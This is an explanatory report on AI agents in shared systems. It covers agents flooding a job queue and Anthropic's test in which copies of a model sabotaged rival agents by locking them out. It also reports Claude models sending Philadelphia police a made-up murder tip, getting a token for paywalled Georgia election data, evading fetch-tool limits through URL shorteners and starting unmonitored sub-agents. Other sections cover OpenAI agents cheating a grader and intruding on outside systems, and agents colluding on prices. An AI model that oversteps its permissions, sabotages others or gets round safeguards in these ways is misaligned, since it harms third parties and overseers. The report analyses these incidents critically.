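At first, all ten agents request a slot once a second and get equal shares. Then one agent starts sending 30 requests a second, which takes almost no extra effort, and gets about three-quarters of the slots. Once the other nine do the same, each agent is back to a tenth of the slots, but the system receives 30 times as many requests as it did at first. If only one agent then slowed down, it would get almost no slots.

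The agents' requests cancel out, like the claims of the ten drivers who all said they were urgent at a junction. But the drivers' claims didn't slow the junction down, whereas each request uses some of the server's capacity. Suppose the server can handle 100 messages a second and drops the rest at random. If 300 requests arrive each second, it loses about two-thirds of all messages, including reports of finished jobs. A slot then stays empty until a report gets through. Agents that receive no answer also have a reason to ask even more often. The server does less work, and every agent is worse off than when they all asked once a second.

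People do this too, for example when they keep reloading a page that sells concert tickets. But people get bored, and not all of them know how to write a program to do it for them. Agents can write one in moments, and copies of the same model are likely to think of it at about the same time. Even when Anthropic let agents write a short story on any subject, several chose the same title. A queue full of agents this similar could jam before the operator noticed anything.

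Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than this, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. That would probably make a flood build up more slowly, but it wouldn't remove the incentive shown in the table, so a mixed group could still reach 300 requests a second.

One solution Anthropic suggests is a central forum where agents can agree on rules. If the ten agents agreed to ask once a second, they would keep the same shares and the system would recover. But Anthropic says this depends on the agents' instructions and motives, and on how inclined the underlying model is to cooperate. Its own results suggest that communication often isn't enough. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where players do best together by cooperating but each can gain by betraying the others, agents that could communicate still all betrayed one another at the same moment.

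Communication can also help agents collude. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers with identical costs in a pricing game. With a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Agents that can agree to share a queue could presumably also agree to keep outsiders from using it. An operator can limit requests without relying on the agents' goodwill.

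### Three agents with conflicting orders

Anthropic's server experiment used three copies of the same model, each working on its own virtual machine through Claude Code, the company's programming tool. A fourth machine held a Python backend (the part of an application that runs on a server). Each agent was told to convert the backend to a different programming language. The agents did not know about one another at the start. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model.

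Agents of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, though the others were only carrying out their own orders. The agents began to sabotage their rivals by locking them out of the server or stopping their processes, and some wrote programs that did this repeatedly.

At least some of the agents recognized that locking others out could hurt people. One agent, running on Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, considered doing so and called the idea "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It then weighed that harm against the risk that the conflict would make the software unusable.

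Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended:

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | An agent ended the conflict by locking the others out |
| Passivity | All the agents except one refused to continue |
| Truce | All the agents agreed to a solution, such as standing down |
| Unsettled | The conflict was never resolved |

Outcomes varied widely by model. With Mythos 5, released in June 2026, 98 per cent of the 120 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, with dozens left unresolved for each model. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

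In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, an agent locked the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. If real customers had been using the software, they could have lost service well before the truce. Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action faster and aren't necessarily better at coordinating.

In the best truces, the agents left each other written apologies, removed their harmful programs, explained that their orders conflicted and asked for a human to step in. This was an impressive response, but it would have been better to raise the conflict before sabotaging anyone.

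Other truces were more questionable. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest over which programming language made the software perform best, and the losers abandoned their users' orders, though those users might reasonably have wanted a say. The agent converting the software to Rust proposed a measurable test that it thought Rust would probably win, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The contest was much better than sabotage, but this agent was still trying to get its way by influencing the rule that would decide the matter.

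All three agents in a run were copies of one model, so the 98 per cent measures how well Mythos 5 cooperates with copies of itself. A truce requires every agent to agree, so a single Opus 4.6 agent that refused might have prevented one in a group with two Mythos 5 agents.

### Did the test cause the conflict?

The experiment's setup made conflict likely. The backend could be converted to only one of the three languages, so at most one agent could succeed. At first, none of the agents knew why its work was being undone. They had broad permissions, including the power to lock one another out, and nobody was in charge of settling disputes. Three human contractors with the same orders would probably also have clashed, at least until they contacted the client.

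The experiment provides little evidence of how often agents who share a server come into conflict, so it doesn't show that they usually attack each other. It provides better evidence of what these models do once they are in a conflict. Every model faced the same one, so the set-up can't explain why Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce and the older models seldom did. The agents could also have stopped and asked for instructions as soon as they discovered each other, since they had no orders to treat the others as enemies.

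It is harder to tell how much of the sabotage depended on the permissions. Anthropic doesn't report a version in which the agents could change the software but not lock each other out, or one in which they had a manager to ask. Either change might have prevented most of the damage, even with the older models.

Anthropic says that behaviour it had observed in real-world deployment inspired the test. This makes the scenario only slightly more credible, because the company doesn't say what happened, how often, or how closely the test resembled it. The broad permissions do seem realistic. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company would a year earlier have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. That level of access is now routine there.

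Contradictory orders are also common in large organisations, where two teams may unknowingly plan different changes to the same software. They usually find out when somebody mentions it in a meeting. Agents that work overnight could do a lot of damage before that happens. But three conflicting rewrites of one program on the same day would be unusual, so the experiment is probably best read as a stress test.

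### Conflicts that nobody designed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with Mythos 5, records an accidental conflict between agents working on mathematics problems. A faulty set-up sometimes started several of them in the same working directory. They shared files, tools and a limit on how often they could call an outside service. Many agents stopped the others' processes and tried to protect their own. Some mistakenly thought that an automatic filter was shutting them down because of particular words in their reasoning. At the time, Anthropic had observed this kind of conflict only once.

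This case weakens the objection that contradictory orders fully explain the agents' behavior. The agents were solving mathematics problems, and one agent's correct answer didn't prevent another from finding its own. At most, they were competing for shared tools and a limited number of calls. But they could stop one another's processes, and they hadn't been told that other agents would be present. Both conditions also existed in the server experiment, and they may have mattered more than the conflicting orders.

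Oddly, the same model behaved very differently in the two cases. This may be because agents on the server had hours to work out who the others were and could leave them messages, while an agent that thinks a filter is stopping its work has nobody to negotiate with. This is a guess, and a single accident provides little evidence to test it.

Mythos 5's many truces also don't show that it is generally cautious. In other tests, Anthropic found that the model occasionally took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8 did. During early use inside the company, it sometimes interpreted users' permissions far too broadly. Measurements of its internal activity indicated that in some cases it recognised it was overstepping.

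rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's analysis of a report by Anthropic, describes a later accident on a shared cluster, a group of linked computers that many people use. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on the cluster, which had very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic's automatic monitoring did not cover any of them. The company discovered them because one of the new agents deleted a large number of jobs.

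Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. This is plausible, since a program that manages many jobs can easily select the wrong ones, but Anthropic can't confirm it because there is no monitoring record. If the explanation is right, the agent wasn't seeking an advantage and the case doesn't belong with the sabotage on the server, though people whose jobs disappeared would have lost the same work either way.

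Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks, although its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of sensitive clusters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, comments that any particular mistake this stupid is unlikely, but that some mistake of this kind will definitely happen. Operators therefore can't rely on foreseeing the exact mistake, but they can reduce the damage from unforeseen ones by limiting what each agent can delete.

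### What universities allow

Many users already compete for limited resources on university research computers. A researcher usually signs in to a login node, a shared computer for editing files and submitting jobs. A scheduler then decides when each job runs on the more powerful compute nodes. Universities disagree about how much of this work an AI agent should be allowed to do.

The University of Arizona has one of the strictest rules. Its *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* prohibits agents from repeatedly taking actions on the university's research computers unless a person approves each one. For example, an agent may not change a program, run it, look at the results and try again until it reaches a goal. It also may not resubmit jobs on its own or direct other agents. Telling an agent to behave safely does not count as human oversight.

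The university's reasons closely match Anthropic's cases. It says agents can generate large numbers of jobs, consume resources unexpectedly and delete data, and their actions can be hard to reconstruct. Staff may stop a suspected agent before they know what its user intended. The university holds researchers responsible for everything an agent does under their accounts, and they can lose access for repeated or significant violations.

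Under the ban, researchers can still train AI models and run chatbots on the machines. They can also use an assistant that suggests or edits code, as long as they keep control of running the code and submitting jobs.

Arizona's rule is simple, and it would have prohibited the behaviour in both of Anthropic's experiments. But it gives up much of what makes agents useful, since programming agents mostly work by trying something, checking the result and trying again. Approval may also become a formality if a researcher has to click "yes" two hundred times in an afternoon. Ordinary scripts with no AI in them can also flood a queue.

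Several other institutions allow agents and restrict where they run or how much they can use:

- The University of Southern California offers two programming agents, Claude Code and Codex, with a safety layer that it built itself. USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents* warns that one wrong command could delete the wrong directory or slow a login node for hundreds of people.
- Purdue University tells users to keep agents' activity on login nodes light and to send real work through the scheduler with time limits, according to Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use*. It is also developing tools that give agents information about its clusters.
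- Harvard's Kempner Institute, in *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster*, tells researchers to run agents on compute nodes and never on login nodes, where they can start long-running processes that take memory and processing power from everyone else.

Case Western Reserve University seems to have changed its mind about agents on login nodes after some experience. Its guidance, *HPC good conduct*, calls them "no longer appropriate" there because they often consume resources and may make the nodes slow or unstable. A draft of the *AI agent guide* for LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, notes that users already monitor and manage jobs with agents. The draft allows this but, like Arizona, makes users responsible for whatever their agents do.

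Sending agents' work through the scheduler is probably the better approach for most research, because the scheduler can apply the same limits to an agent as to the account's owner. An agent that submits too many jobs then mainly uses up its owner's share. But limits on computing time do less to protect files. At the University of Southern California, several members of each project share storage, so one researcher's agent could delete a colleague's data.

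A quota on jobs or computing time also wouldn't necessarily stop a flood of requests like the one in Anthropic's experiment, where the agents made millions of requests and got only 117 jobs accepted. The University of Wisconsin's computing centre, CHTC, suggests that researchers give their agents a file of instructions, including one not to check the queue in a loop or poll it frequently, but warns that the file is no substitute for reviewing what the agent does. An agent might ignore the instruction, so a limit on requests that the queue itself enforces would be safer.

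## AI agents misusing real websites and services

In Anthropic's queue and server experiments, AI agents mostly interfered with one another. In the company's other testing and everyday work, Claude models submitted forms and collected data on real websites in ways nobody had intended. Anthropic published several of these cases on October 9, 2026. The best documented is a false tip to the police about a murder.

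### A witness who did not exist

In an automated test on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). One of the pages, on a Philadelphia police site, was about unsolved murders and had a form for tips, which the model filled in and submitted.

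The message said that the writer might have information about the case and had seen "someone matching the description in the area" around that time. The model had invented this, and the page didn't include a description of the killer.

Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, buy anything, enter personal data or submit anything destructive. Submitting a made-up sighting in a murder case is destructive in any ordinary sense of the word, although on a narrow reading the model followed its instructions, which did not prohibit using forms. A person with the same assignment should have chosen a harmless task, such as looking up a case on the site, or filled in the form without submitting it.

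The model was only trying to complete an example task, but the police would have had to investigate the tip. A tip line has to accept anonymous messages because some witnesses are afraid to give their names, so strict authentication would drive away some of the people the police most want to hear from. The police have to check the claim itself instead, which for a murder tip takes a detective's time and perhaps an awkward visit to somebody who happens to live on the street it named.

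No detective spent time on the false tip in this case. The police found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It isn't clear whether a filter or a person marked it, or why. A vague message like this one is easy to dismiss, but a more capable model might have included details from the page and made the tip look worth following up.

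Anthropic told the police about the message on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police looked for the message only because Anthropic told them about it. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said technology companies must take all necessary steps to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

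In another such case from Anthropic's report, a model submitted forms on an unnamed government website instead of stopping before submission.

### Georgia's election data

Claude models also bypassed restrictions to get data that required an access token or payment. An access token is a piece of text that a website issues to a visitor's software, which sends it with each request to show that it has permission. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

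About two weeks later, *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026) reported an incident that fits this description. *Anthropic’s Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (Reuters, 2026) also connects the incident to Anthropic's report, though Anthropic doesn't seem to have confirmed that Georgia was one of the cases in it.

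Claude was gathering public data for a statistics project inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026) quotes a company statement saying that the model, "without being asked to", requested a token for a Georgia state dashboard whose information normally costs money. Claude got the token and retrieved aggregate counts. Anthropic says the model retrieved no individual voter's record. Georgia's deputy secretary of state, Jordan Fuchs, said the query did not reach the voter registration system, according to EconoTimes' *Claude’s Georgia Data Hub Query Returned Aggregate Counts, Anthropic Says* (2026).

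If there really was a fee, the state lost that money, and anyone who had paid for the same numbers was treated unfairly. But Georgia's secretary of state's office said the information was available on its free public Data Hub, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026). If so, Claude used an odd method to get information it could have had for free.

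Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate its own model's misconduct, which supports its account. Axios also attributed the paywall story to both Georgia officials and the company. Both accounts could be true if the state sold the data in one place and gave it away in another. Either way, a person on the project should have looked for a free source and, if there was only a paid one, asked whoever ran the project whether to pay.

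The website issued the token itself, so Claude didn't need to steal a password or pose as someone else. That makes the case less serious than a break-in, but Claude still may not have been entitled to the data. A website can fail to block a way of getting data that most users would understand they aren't supposed to use.

### Short links

Anthropic also found Claude using "URL shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool". A fetch tool lets a model retrieve web pages, and developers can restrict what it retrieves. A URL shortening service provides a short web address that leads to the same page as a longer one.

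The goal was presumably to retrieve something that the tool would not retrieve directly. This probably did little harm to the link-shortening services, since they handle links for anyone. It was a bigger problem for Anthropic, which could no longer rely on a limit it had set for its own model. Developers may set such limits to keep a model away from unsafe pages, for example, or to keep a test fair.

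A person who ran into the limit should have told whoever was responsible for the tool which page they needed and why. They might well have been given access, since some limits block harmless pages by mistake. The developer would also have learned that the limit was causing trouble, which a quiet workaround hides.

### Why the models didn't stop

Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence". In these cases, Claude can't complete a task as given and works around the restriction when it should stop. In the cases that Anthropic describes in detail, the models were doing ordinary work that didn't call for an attack, such as searching the web, analysing scientific data or filling in forms, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026).

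The diagnosis fits the short links well, and it fits Georgia if there was a fee. It doesn't fit the police tip, because that model met no obstacle. Its task was so loosely worded that sending a false tip counted as completing it. Anthropic's claim is only about most of the behaviours, so the tip may be an exception, but the two problems probably need different remedies, because a model that is good at stopping when it meets an obstacle could still have sent the tip.

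Persistence is also a large part of what makes agents useful. If one source of data is offline, a good agent looks for another without having to ask its user. This becomes a problem when someone has put the obstacle there on purpose. A person can usually tell a broken page from a restricted one, but an agent may see much the same error message in both cases. Developers of websites and tools could help by stating in the message that access is restricted and whom to ask. This would not stop a model that recognizes the restriction and bypasses it anyway.

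Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures if its test questions had spelled out the target, the permitted actions and the boundaries of the network. But people give agents vague tasks every day, and no list of prohibitions is complete. Haiku 4.5 had a list of five and found a harmful action that the list didn't clearly cover.

### Rewarding an agent for giving up

How developers score agents in training could explain some of this persistence. If an agent gets one point for completing a task and nothing otherwise, honest effort on a blocked task scores zero. A workaround that succeeds one time in five scores 0.2 on average, so training will favour it.

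The developer could give the agent 0.3 points for stopping and explaining the obstacle. Stopping would then earn more than the workaround. But it would also earn more, on average, than honest effort on an unblocked task the agent could solve one time in four, so the agent would learn to give up on hard problems.

Another option is to subtract a point whenever the developer catches a workaround:

average score for a workaround = 0.2 − chance of getting caught

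A workaround is worse for the agent than stopping for no points only if the developer catches more than one in five. This approach doesn't penalize honest effort on hard tasks, but it relies on good monitoring. If the monitoring catches only clumsy workarounds, the agent may learn to use subtle ones.

Anthropic hasn't published enough about its training to show whether scores like these caused any of its cases. It says it is changing the training to make further misbehaviour less likely.

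### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's most drastic change was to switch off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic says it will keep access off until it has confirmed that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". Without internet access, the model could not have submitted the form that sent the police tip.

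It would not have prevented the Georgia incident, which happened while staff were using Claude for a project. Anthropic says it has added separate measures to block that kind of action but hasn't described them in detail. It also relies on several layers of defence, including alignment training and classifiers, which are programs designed to recognise harmful behaviour. This seems sensible because agents need the internet for most errands, and customers will keep sending them to real websites.

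### Was the impact really minimal?

Anthropic says the cases it has identified so far had "minimal real-world impact". It also considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July and September. It briefed the White House on the cases that involved US government agencies and notified each agency.

On the known facts, Anthropic is right about the impact. Nothing came of the false tip, and the Georgia query returned totals that anyone could buy or perhaps get for free. But this was partly luck. Anthropic's safeguards did not stop the model from sending the tip, which happened to land in a spam folder.

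The police objected to the delay and the risk, and both complaints are fair. A company that tests agents on other people's websites should know within days what the agents have sent there. If the tip had reached a detective, he or she could have wasted effort on it during those 81 days. Critics have also called for more regulation of AI companies, according to the Associated Press, amid concern about agents interfering with government websites and health data.

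Small harms can also add up across many sites. If agents made a million visits to web pages each day and submitted a false form on one visit in 100,000, they would submit 10 false forms a day. If each took an employee 20 minutes to check, the checks would take 200 minutes a day in total.

1,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10 false forms a day

10 × 20 minutes = 200 minutes, or a little over three hours of staff time

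Ten offices might each lose 20 minutes without having much reason to suspect an AI agent. With a hundred million visits a day, the loss would come to more than 300 hours, though each office could still truthfully call its own loss minimal.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the cases. The Philadelphia police did not know that a model had written to them, and might never have found out without the company's notice. The problem isn't confined to one company, since OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September. Comparisons between companies are unreliable because a company that looks harder and publishes more will seem to have worse models.

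### Tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in the company's cybersecurity tests misused a shared internal software server in July 2026. The server failed under their activity, and the agents went on to outside systems.

Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI says that the agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible, and that some tried riskier methods as they reasoned more about it.

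This supports Anthropic's diagnosis, because it comes from another company's models and links the trouble to tasks on which the agents were stuck. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because an agent that finishes a task quickly has no reason to discuss it, so hard tasks would dominate the conversation even if every agent behaved perfectly. The number shows which tasks the agents sought help with, but not how many agents would have broken the rules on easier ones.

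Being stuck doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior either. Some already had the correct answer, usually by cheating, but kept going for days because they believed the automatic grader would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's grader didn't check this, so the extra intrusions gained them nothing. These agents seem to have been pursuing a score, and even an easy task might not have stopped them from trying to cheat.

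The tests also required the agents to break into software, and OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards. An agent booking a parking permit has much less reason to think about attacks, but it could be just as unable to finish its task if the permit office never answers.

### Traffic signals and power grids

As of early December 2026, no AI agent is publicly known to have manipulated traffic signals, a power grid or any other physical control system on its own initiative. The simulated cars in Monaco come closest among the cases here, but researchers built them to deceive the signals, and they delayed no real drivers.

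The most likely reason for the clean record is that few general-purpose agents have access to such equipment. Operators also tend to be cautious about what they connect to it. The record is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave if it had access and its task was blocked. Maryland's clean record on signal transmitters had the same weakness.

A case might also have gone unnoticed. The police in Philadelphia had the false tip in their records for almost three months without knowing that a model had written it. A false request to a traffic signal would leave even less evidence, perhaps a single line in a log. If an AI company found the case first, it might withhold the name of the city, as Anthropic withheld the names of the agencies in its report.

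An agent could affect the equipment without having access to it, for example by sending a navigation app false reports of blocked roads. No public case shows an agent doing this unprompted either, but a false report of a road closure is not much different from a false murder tip.

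## Checking who is asking and whether the claim is true

Authentication can stop a commuter who uses a cheap transmitter to change traffic lights. An ambulance driver who changes them on the way to lunch is an authorized user, so the system can only stop the driver by checking whether there is an emergency. AI agents may also be authorized to use a website or a traffic signal and still send it false information.

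### From a matching signal to a vehicle code

In the oldest vehicle-based design for giving ambulances green lights, the receiver at the traffic signal accepts any light that flashes in the right way. This design is cheap and never rejects a real ambulance with a working transmitter, but it also gave the Longmont driver green lights for two years.

A later design adds a vehicle code, a number that the ambulance's transmitter sends with its request. The receiver grants the request only if the number is on its list. If each vehicle has its own number, the city can also see which vehicle made a request, and it can delete the number of a transmitter that goes missing.

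A fixed code is weak because the ambulance has to transmit it every time it needs a green light, and the receiver will accept it from anyone who learns it. Encryption makes the code harder to learn but adds to the cost. Someone also has to keep the lists of accepted codes up to date, because an ambulance from the next town can't trigger a green light unless the city has added its code.

### How a digital signature works

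A digital signature lets a sender prove that it holds a secret without sending it. The ambulance's device has a private key, which it never reveals, and a mathematically linked public key, which anyone may have.

A toy example shows how this works. Suppose the ambulance's request boils down to the number 4 and its private key is 7. The device raises 4 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

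4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16, so the signature is 16

The receiver has the public key, which is 3, and the same 33. It raises the signature to the third power and again keeps the remainder:

16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4, which gives back 4

This matches the request, so the signature is valid. If someone had changed the request to 5 on the way, the numbers would no longer match. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key from the public one, but real keys are long enough to make that impractical. Connected vehicles use a different kind of arithmetic, but still only the holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature. If the signed message includes the time, a recording of it is useless later.

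The receiver still has to find out whether the public key belongs to an ambulance. The US Department of Transportation's *Security Credential Management System (SCMS) Technical Primer* (2019) explains that a certificate authority checks the device and issues a certificate, a short signed file that ties the public key to what its holder may do. The receiver can check any certificate from that authority using only the authority's own public key. An ambulance from the next town can therefore get a green light even if nobody has added it to a list.

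Certificates expire, which limits how long a mistake or theft can cause harm. The authority can also revoke a certificate early by adding it to a list of certificates that devices should no longer trust. But a revocation only takes effect once a receiver has the updated list, so a receiver without a network connection may go on accepting a stolen device until the device's certificates expire.

Signatures cost more than codes. Each vehicle needs secure hardware for its private key, and the city needs a certificate supplier and a way to deliver new certificates to its equipment. Roadside computers also need enough processing power to check the signatures on 1,000 messages a second if 100 vehicles near an intersection each broadcast ten messages a second.

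A signed request from the ambulance driver going to lunch would pass all of this.

### The American scheme for connected vehicles

The United States has a common format for these requests. SAE International's *Minimum Requirements to Support Traffic Signal Priority and Preemption* (2025), an engineering standard, covers the radio messages between vehicles and intersections. An intersection broadcasts that it accepts requests. The ambulance sends a Signal Request Message, and the intersection replies with a Signal Status Message, so the crew can learn the outcome before they reach the intersection.

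The certificates come from the Security Credential Management System. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the original design, which a partnership of carmakers developed. "V2X" means communication between a vehicle and anything around it. Several companies now sell the certificates, according to USDOT's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Security*, and a device has to pass security tests before it can enrol.

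Each certificate lists the services its holder may use and its specific permissions within them, according to the Connected Vehicle Pooled Fund Study (2022), a joint programme of transport agencies. Different vehicles can therefore have different permissions, and a school bus could have a certificate that covers signal priority but not preemption. In Georgia, two school buses with signal priority at 62 intersections cut their travel time by 13 per cent, according to USDOT's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Communications*.

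Ordinary cars broadcast their position all the time, so if a car signed every message with the same certificate, anyone with enough receivers could track it. To protect privacy, cars use pseudonym certificates, which don't identify the car or its owner. A car typically has about 20 that are valid for the same week and switches between them, by default every five minutes.

This makes tracking harder but not impossible. The 20 certificates are meant for a car that drives two hours a day:

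14 hours a week = 840 minutes = 168 five-minute periods

168 ÷ 20 = about 8 periods for each certificate

An observer could link those eight short stretches of driving to one another, but not to the rest of the week. New York's test of the technology included taxis that drove 12 hours a day. With 20 certificates, a taxi would have used each one about 50 times a week. The city negotiated for 60 certificates per taxi, which reduced this to about 17 times.

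New York also found that a taxi circling Manhattan could keep the same certificate for a long time, because a car didn't have to change certificates while it was within two kilometres of where it had last done so. The city therefore made its vehicles switch after two kilometres of driving or five minutes, whichever came first.

The system also protects drivers from the people who run it. Two organisations each hold part of the information that links a car's pseudonyms, so neither can follow a car alone. They combine their parts only to revoke a device. Revocation is necessary because a device can store up to three years of weekly certificates in advance, and a thief's device would otherwise switch to the next set each week.

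Ambulances, fire trucks and buses use identity certificates when they ask for a green light. They give up anonymity in exchange for this privilege, which seems fair, but a long record of where an ambulance stopped could reveal which households had called one.

A device can lose its certificates if other devices report it for sending impossible data, such as a car's speed of 150 miles an hour or a position hundreds of miles away. This form of anomaly detection wouldn't catch the ambulance driver going to lunch, whose reported position and speed are accurate. Certificates also protect only the messages between devices, so the city's signal computer, which the two Los Angeles engineers broke into, needs its own security.

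### Comparing the request with a dispatch record

In a centralised design, the ambulance's request goes to a traffic centre, where software can check it against evidence that didn't come from the driver. The software checks whether a dispatcher has assigned that ambulance to an urgent call, and whether the ambulance is near the intersection and heading towards the patient or a hospital. If the dispatch record shows that the ambulance is between calls, the driver's claim to need a green light looks false.

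This is the only design that actually checks whether the claim is true. A dispatcher could still invent a call to help a friend, but that would take two dishonest people and leave a record that supervisors can review.

The main drawback is having to connect two departments' computers and keep the connection running. Sharing dispatch records would also reduce privacy, because they contain addresses and medical details. The traffic centre doesn't need those details, so the dispatch system could make the comparison itself and send back only a yes or a no.

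The table shows what would happen to several requests if a city refused everything that failed a check.

| Who asks | Any matching signal | Vehicle code | Signed message | Signature and dispatch check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuter with a bought transmitter | Green | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Someone who has learned a valid code | Green | Green | Refused | Refused |
| Thief with an ambulance's device | Green | Green until the city deletes the code | Green until revocation or expiry | Refused |
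| Ambulance driver going to lunch | Green | Green | Green | Refused |
| Real ambulance with an expired certificate | Green | Green | Refused | Refused |
| Real ambulance with no call on record yet | Green | Green | Green | Refused |

The last two rows are the downside of the others. A crew may have no call on record because a passer-by flagged them down, or because they came from another county with its own dispatch system. If the connection between the two computers fails, no ambulance has a call on record.

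### The danger of refusing a real ambulance

Even a very accurate check can do more harm than good if false requests are rare. Suppose a city's signals receive 10,000 preemption requests a month, of which 10 are false. The dispatch check catches all 10, but it also finds no match for 1 per cent of the real ones:

9,990 × 1% = about 100 real requests refused

By the earlier estimate, a false request delays drivers on the cross street by about 500 seconds in total. Stopping 10 false requests saves about 83 minutes, spread over 200 drivers. If each refused crew loses 30 seconds, as at the busy intersections in Fairfax County, the refusals delay emergency crews by a total of 50 minutes. Delaying ambulances and fire engines by 50 minutes is much worse than keeping drivers at red lights for a combined 83 minutes.

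A crew that doesn't get a green light may be delayed or have to cross against the red. Emergency medical officials in the Virginia city that excluded ambulances also cited the risk of crashes, FireRescue1 reported.

A city should usually grant a properly signed emergency request and check the dispatch record afterwards. An ambulance driver who requested a green light on his way to lunch would get it, but his supervisor could see the next morning that he wasn't on an emergency call. That would probably deter a driver who could lose his job. It would be less likely to deter someone using a stolen device, so the city would still need to revoke missing devices quickly.

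Expired certificates need a different solution, because they can block a real crew before anyone considers the emergency. USDOT's primer warns that a device with no valid certificates stops transmitting, and that early users had to restart such devices to get new ones. In Wyoming, trucks passed roadside equipment too rarely to keep some short-lived certificates valid. The state switched its distress messages to pseudonym certificates, which a truck could store for three years.

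Cities could warn the garage well before an ambulance's certificates expire, and accept them for a few days afterward. A stolen device would then also work for a few extra days unless someone had revoked its certificates. That risk seems worth taking for an emergency vehicle.

### How far the technology has spread

Signed requests are in use in 2026, but most American signals probably don't support them. In January 2017 the federal government proposed to require the necessary radios in new cars and light trucks. It later dropped the idea, according to LAist's *U.S. presses the reset button on technology that lets cars talk*. A federal plan from August 2024 instead aimed to have the roadside equipment on 20 per cent of the National Highway System and at signals in 25 per cent of the largest metropolitan areas by 2028.

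Federal grants totaling $60 million fund projects led from Arizona, Texas and Utah. The Texas and Utah teams demonstrated preemption for emergency vehicles in July and August 2026, and Arizona's demonstration was due later that year, according to USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone*. The Arizona project, in Maricopa County, plans to equip 750 intersections and about 400 emergency, freight and transit vehicles, according to ITS America's *Saving Lives with Connectivity*.

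Georgia has gone further than most states. METRO Magazine reports that the state had connected-vehicle technology at more than 1,200 signalised intersections. That is few compared with the 26,500 intersections that had some kind of preemption in 2002, and an intersection with the technology doesn't necessarily use it to check emergency requests.

Cities are also starting smaller projects. *Detroit Fire Department uses new tech that turns traffic lights green* (Wolchek, 2026) and *When seconds count* (Ulcinaite, 2026) describe a pilot in Detroit that changes the lights ahead of ambulances and fire trucks. A pilot like this is a good chance to test a dispatch check without refusing anyone. Staff could compare each request with the call records and count how often a real emergency had no match. If that happened to one request in a hundred, the city would know not to require a match for a green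 light.

Old equipment will delay the change, because traffic signals and the contracts for them last for many years. *Miovision, Harris County, TX, Emergency Service Districts to Upgrade 437 Intersections* (Baker, 2026), a company press release, announced a 12-year partnership, so choices made there in 2026 may still matter in 2038. Mistakes can also be expensive to fix. If a city enrols its devices without the right permissions, workers may have to remove them from poles or vehicles and set them up again.

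During the changeover, many signals will have to accept both old and new requests. These signals will be no more secure than before, because a cheat can still use the old method. But if a city switches off the old method too soon, crews without the new equipment lose preemption, including crews from neighbouring towns. It makes sense to equip the vehicles first and then switch off the old receivers one area at a time.

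### Credentials for AI agents

Many people let an agent log in with their own password, which lets it do anything they can do on the site. NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* recommends that each agent have its own identity and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. A city website could then record that an agent submitted a form on behalf of a particular resident.

Software's equivalent of the vehicle code is the API key, a long password that one program sends to another. Anyone who obtains the key can use it. Agents carry these keys between many tools, and people often leave them unprotected in files. NIST points to methods that, like a signed green-light request, require the sender to prove that it holds a private key, so a stolen token is of little use without that key.

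Permission should also be narrow and brief. Suppose a resident asks an agent to apply for a parking permit. The agent could receive a token that allows one permit application on one website until five o'clock. If the agent tried to file a complaint about a neighbour's car, the website would reject the complaint, however good the agent thought its reasons were. The token's limits would also reduce the damage if someone stole it.

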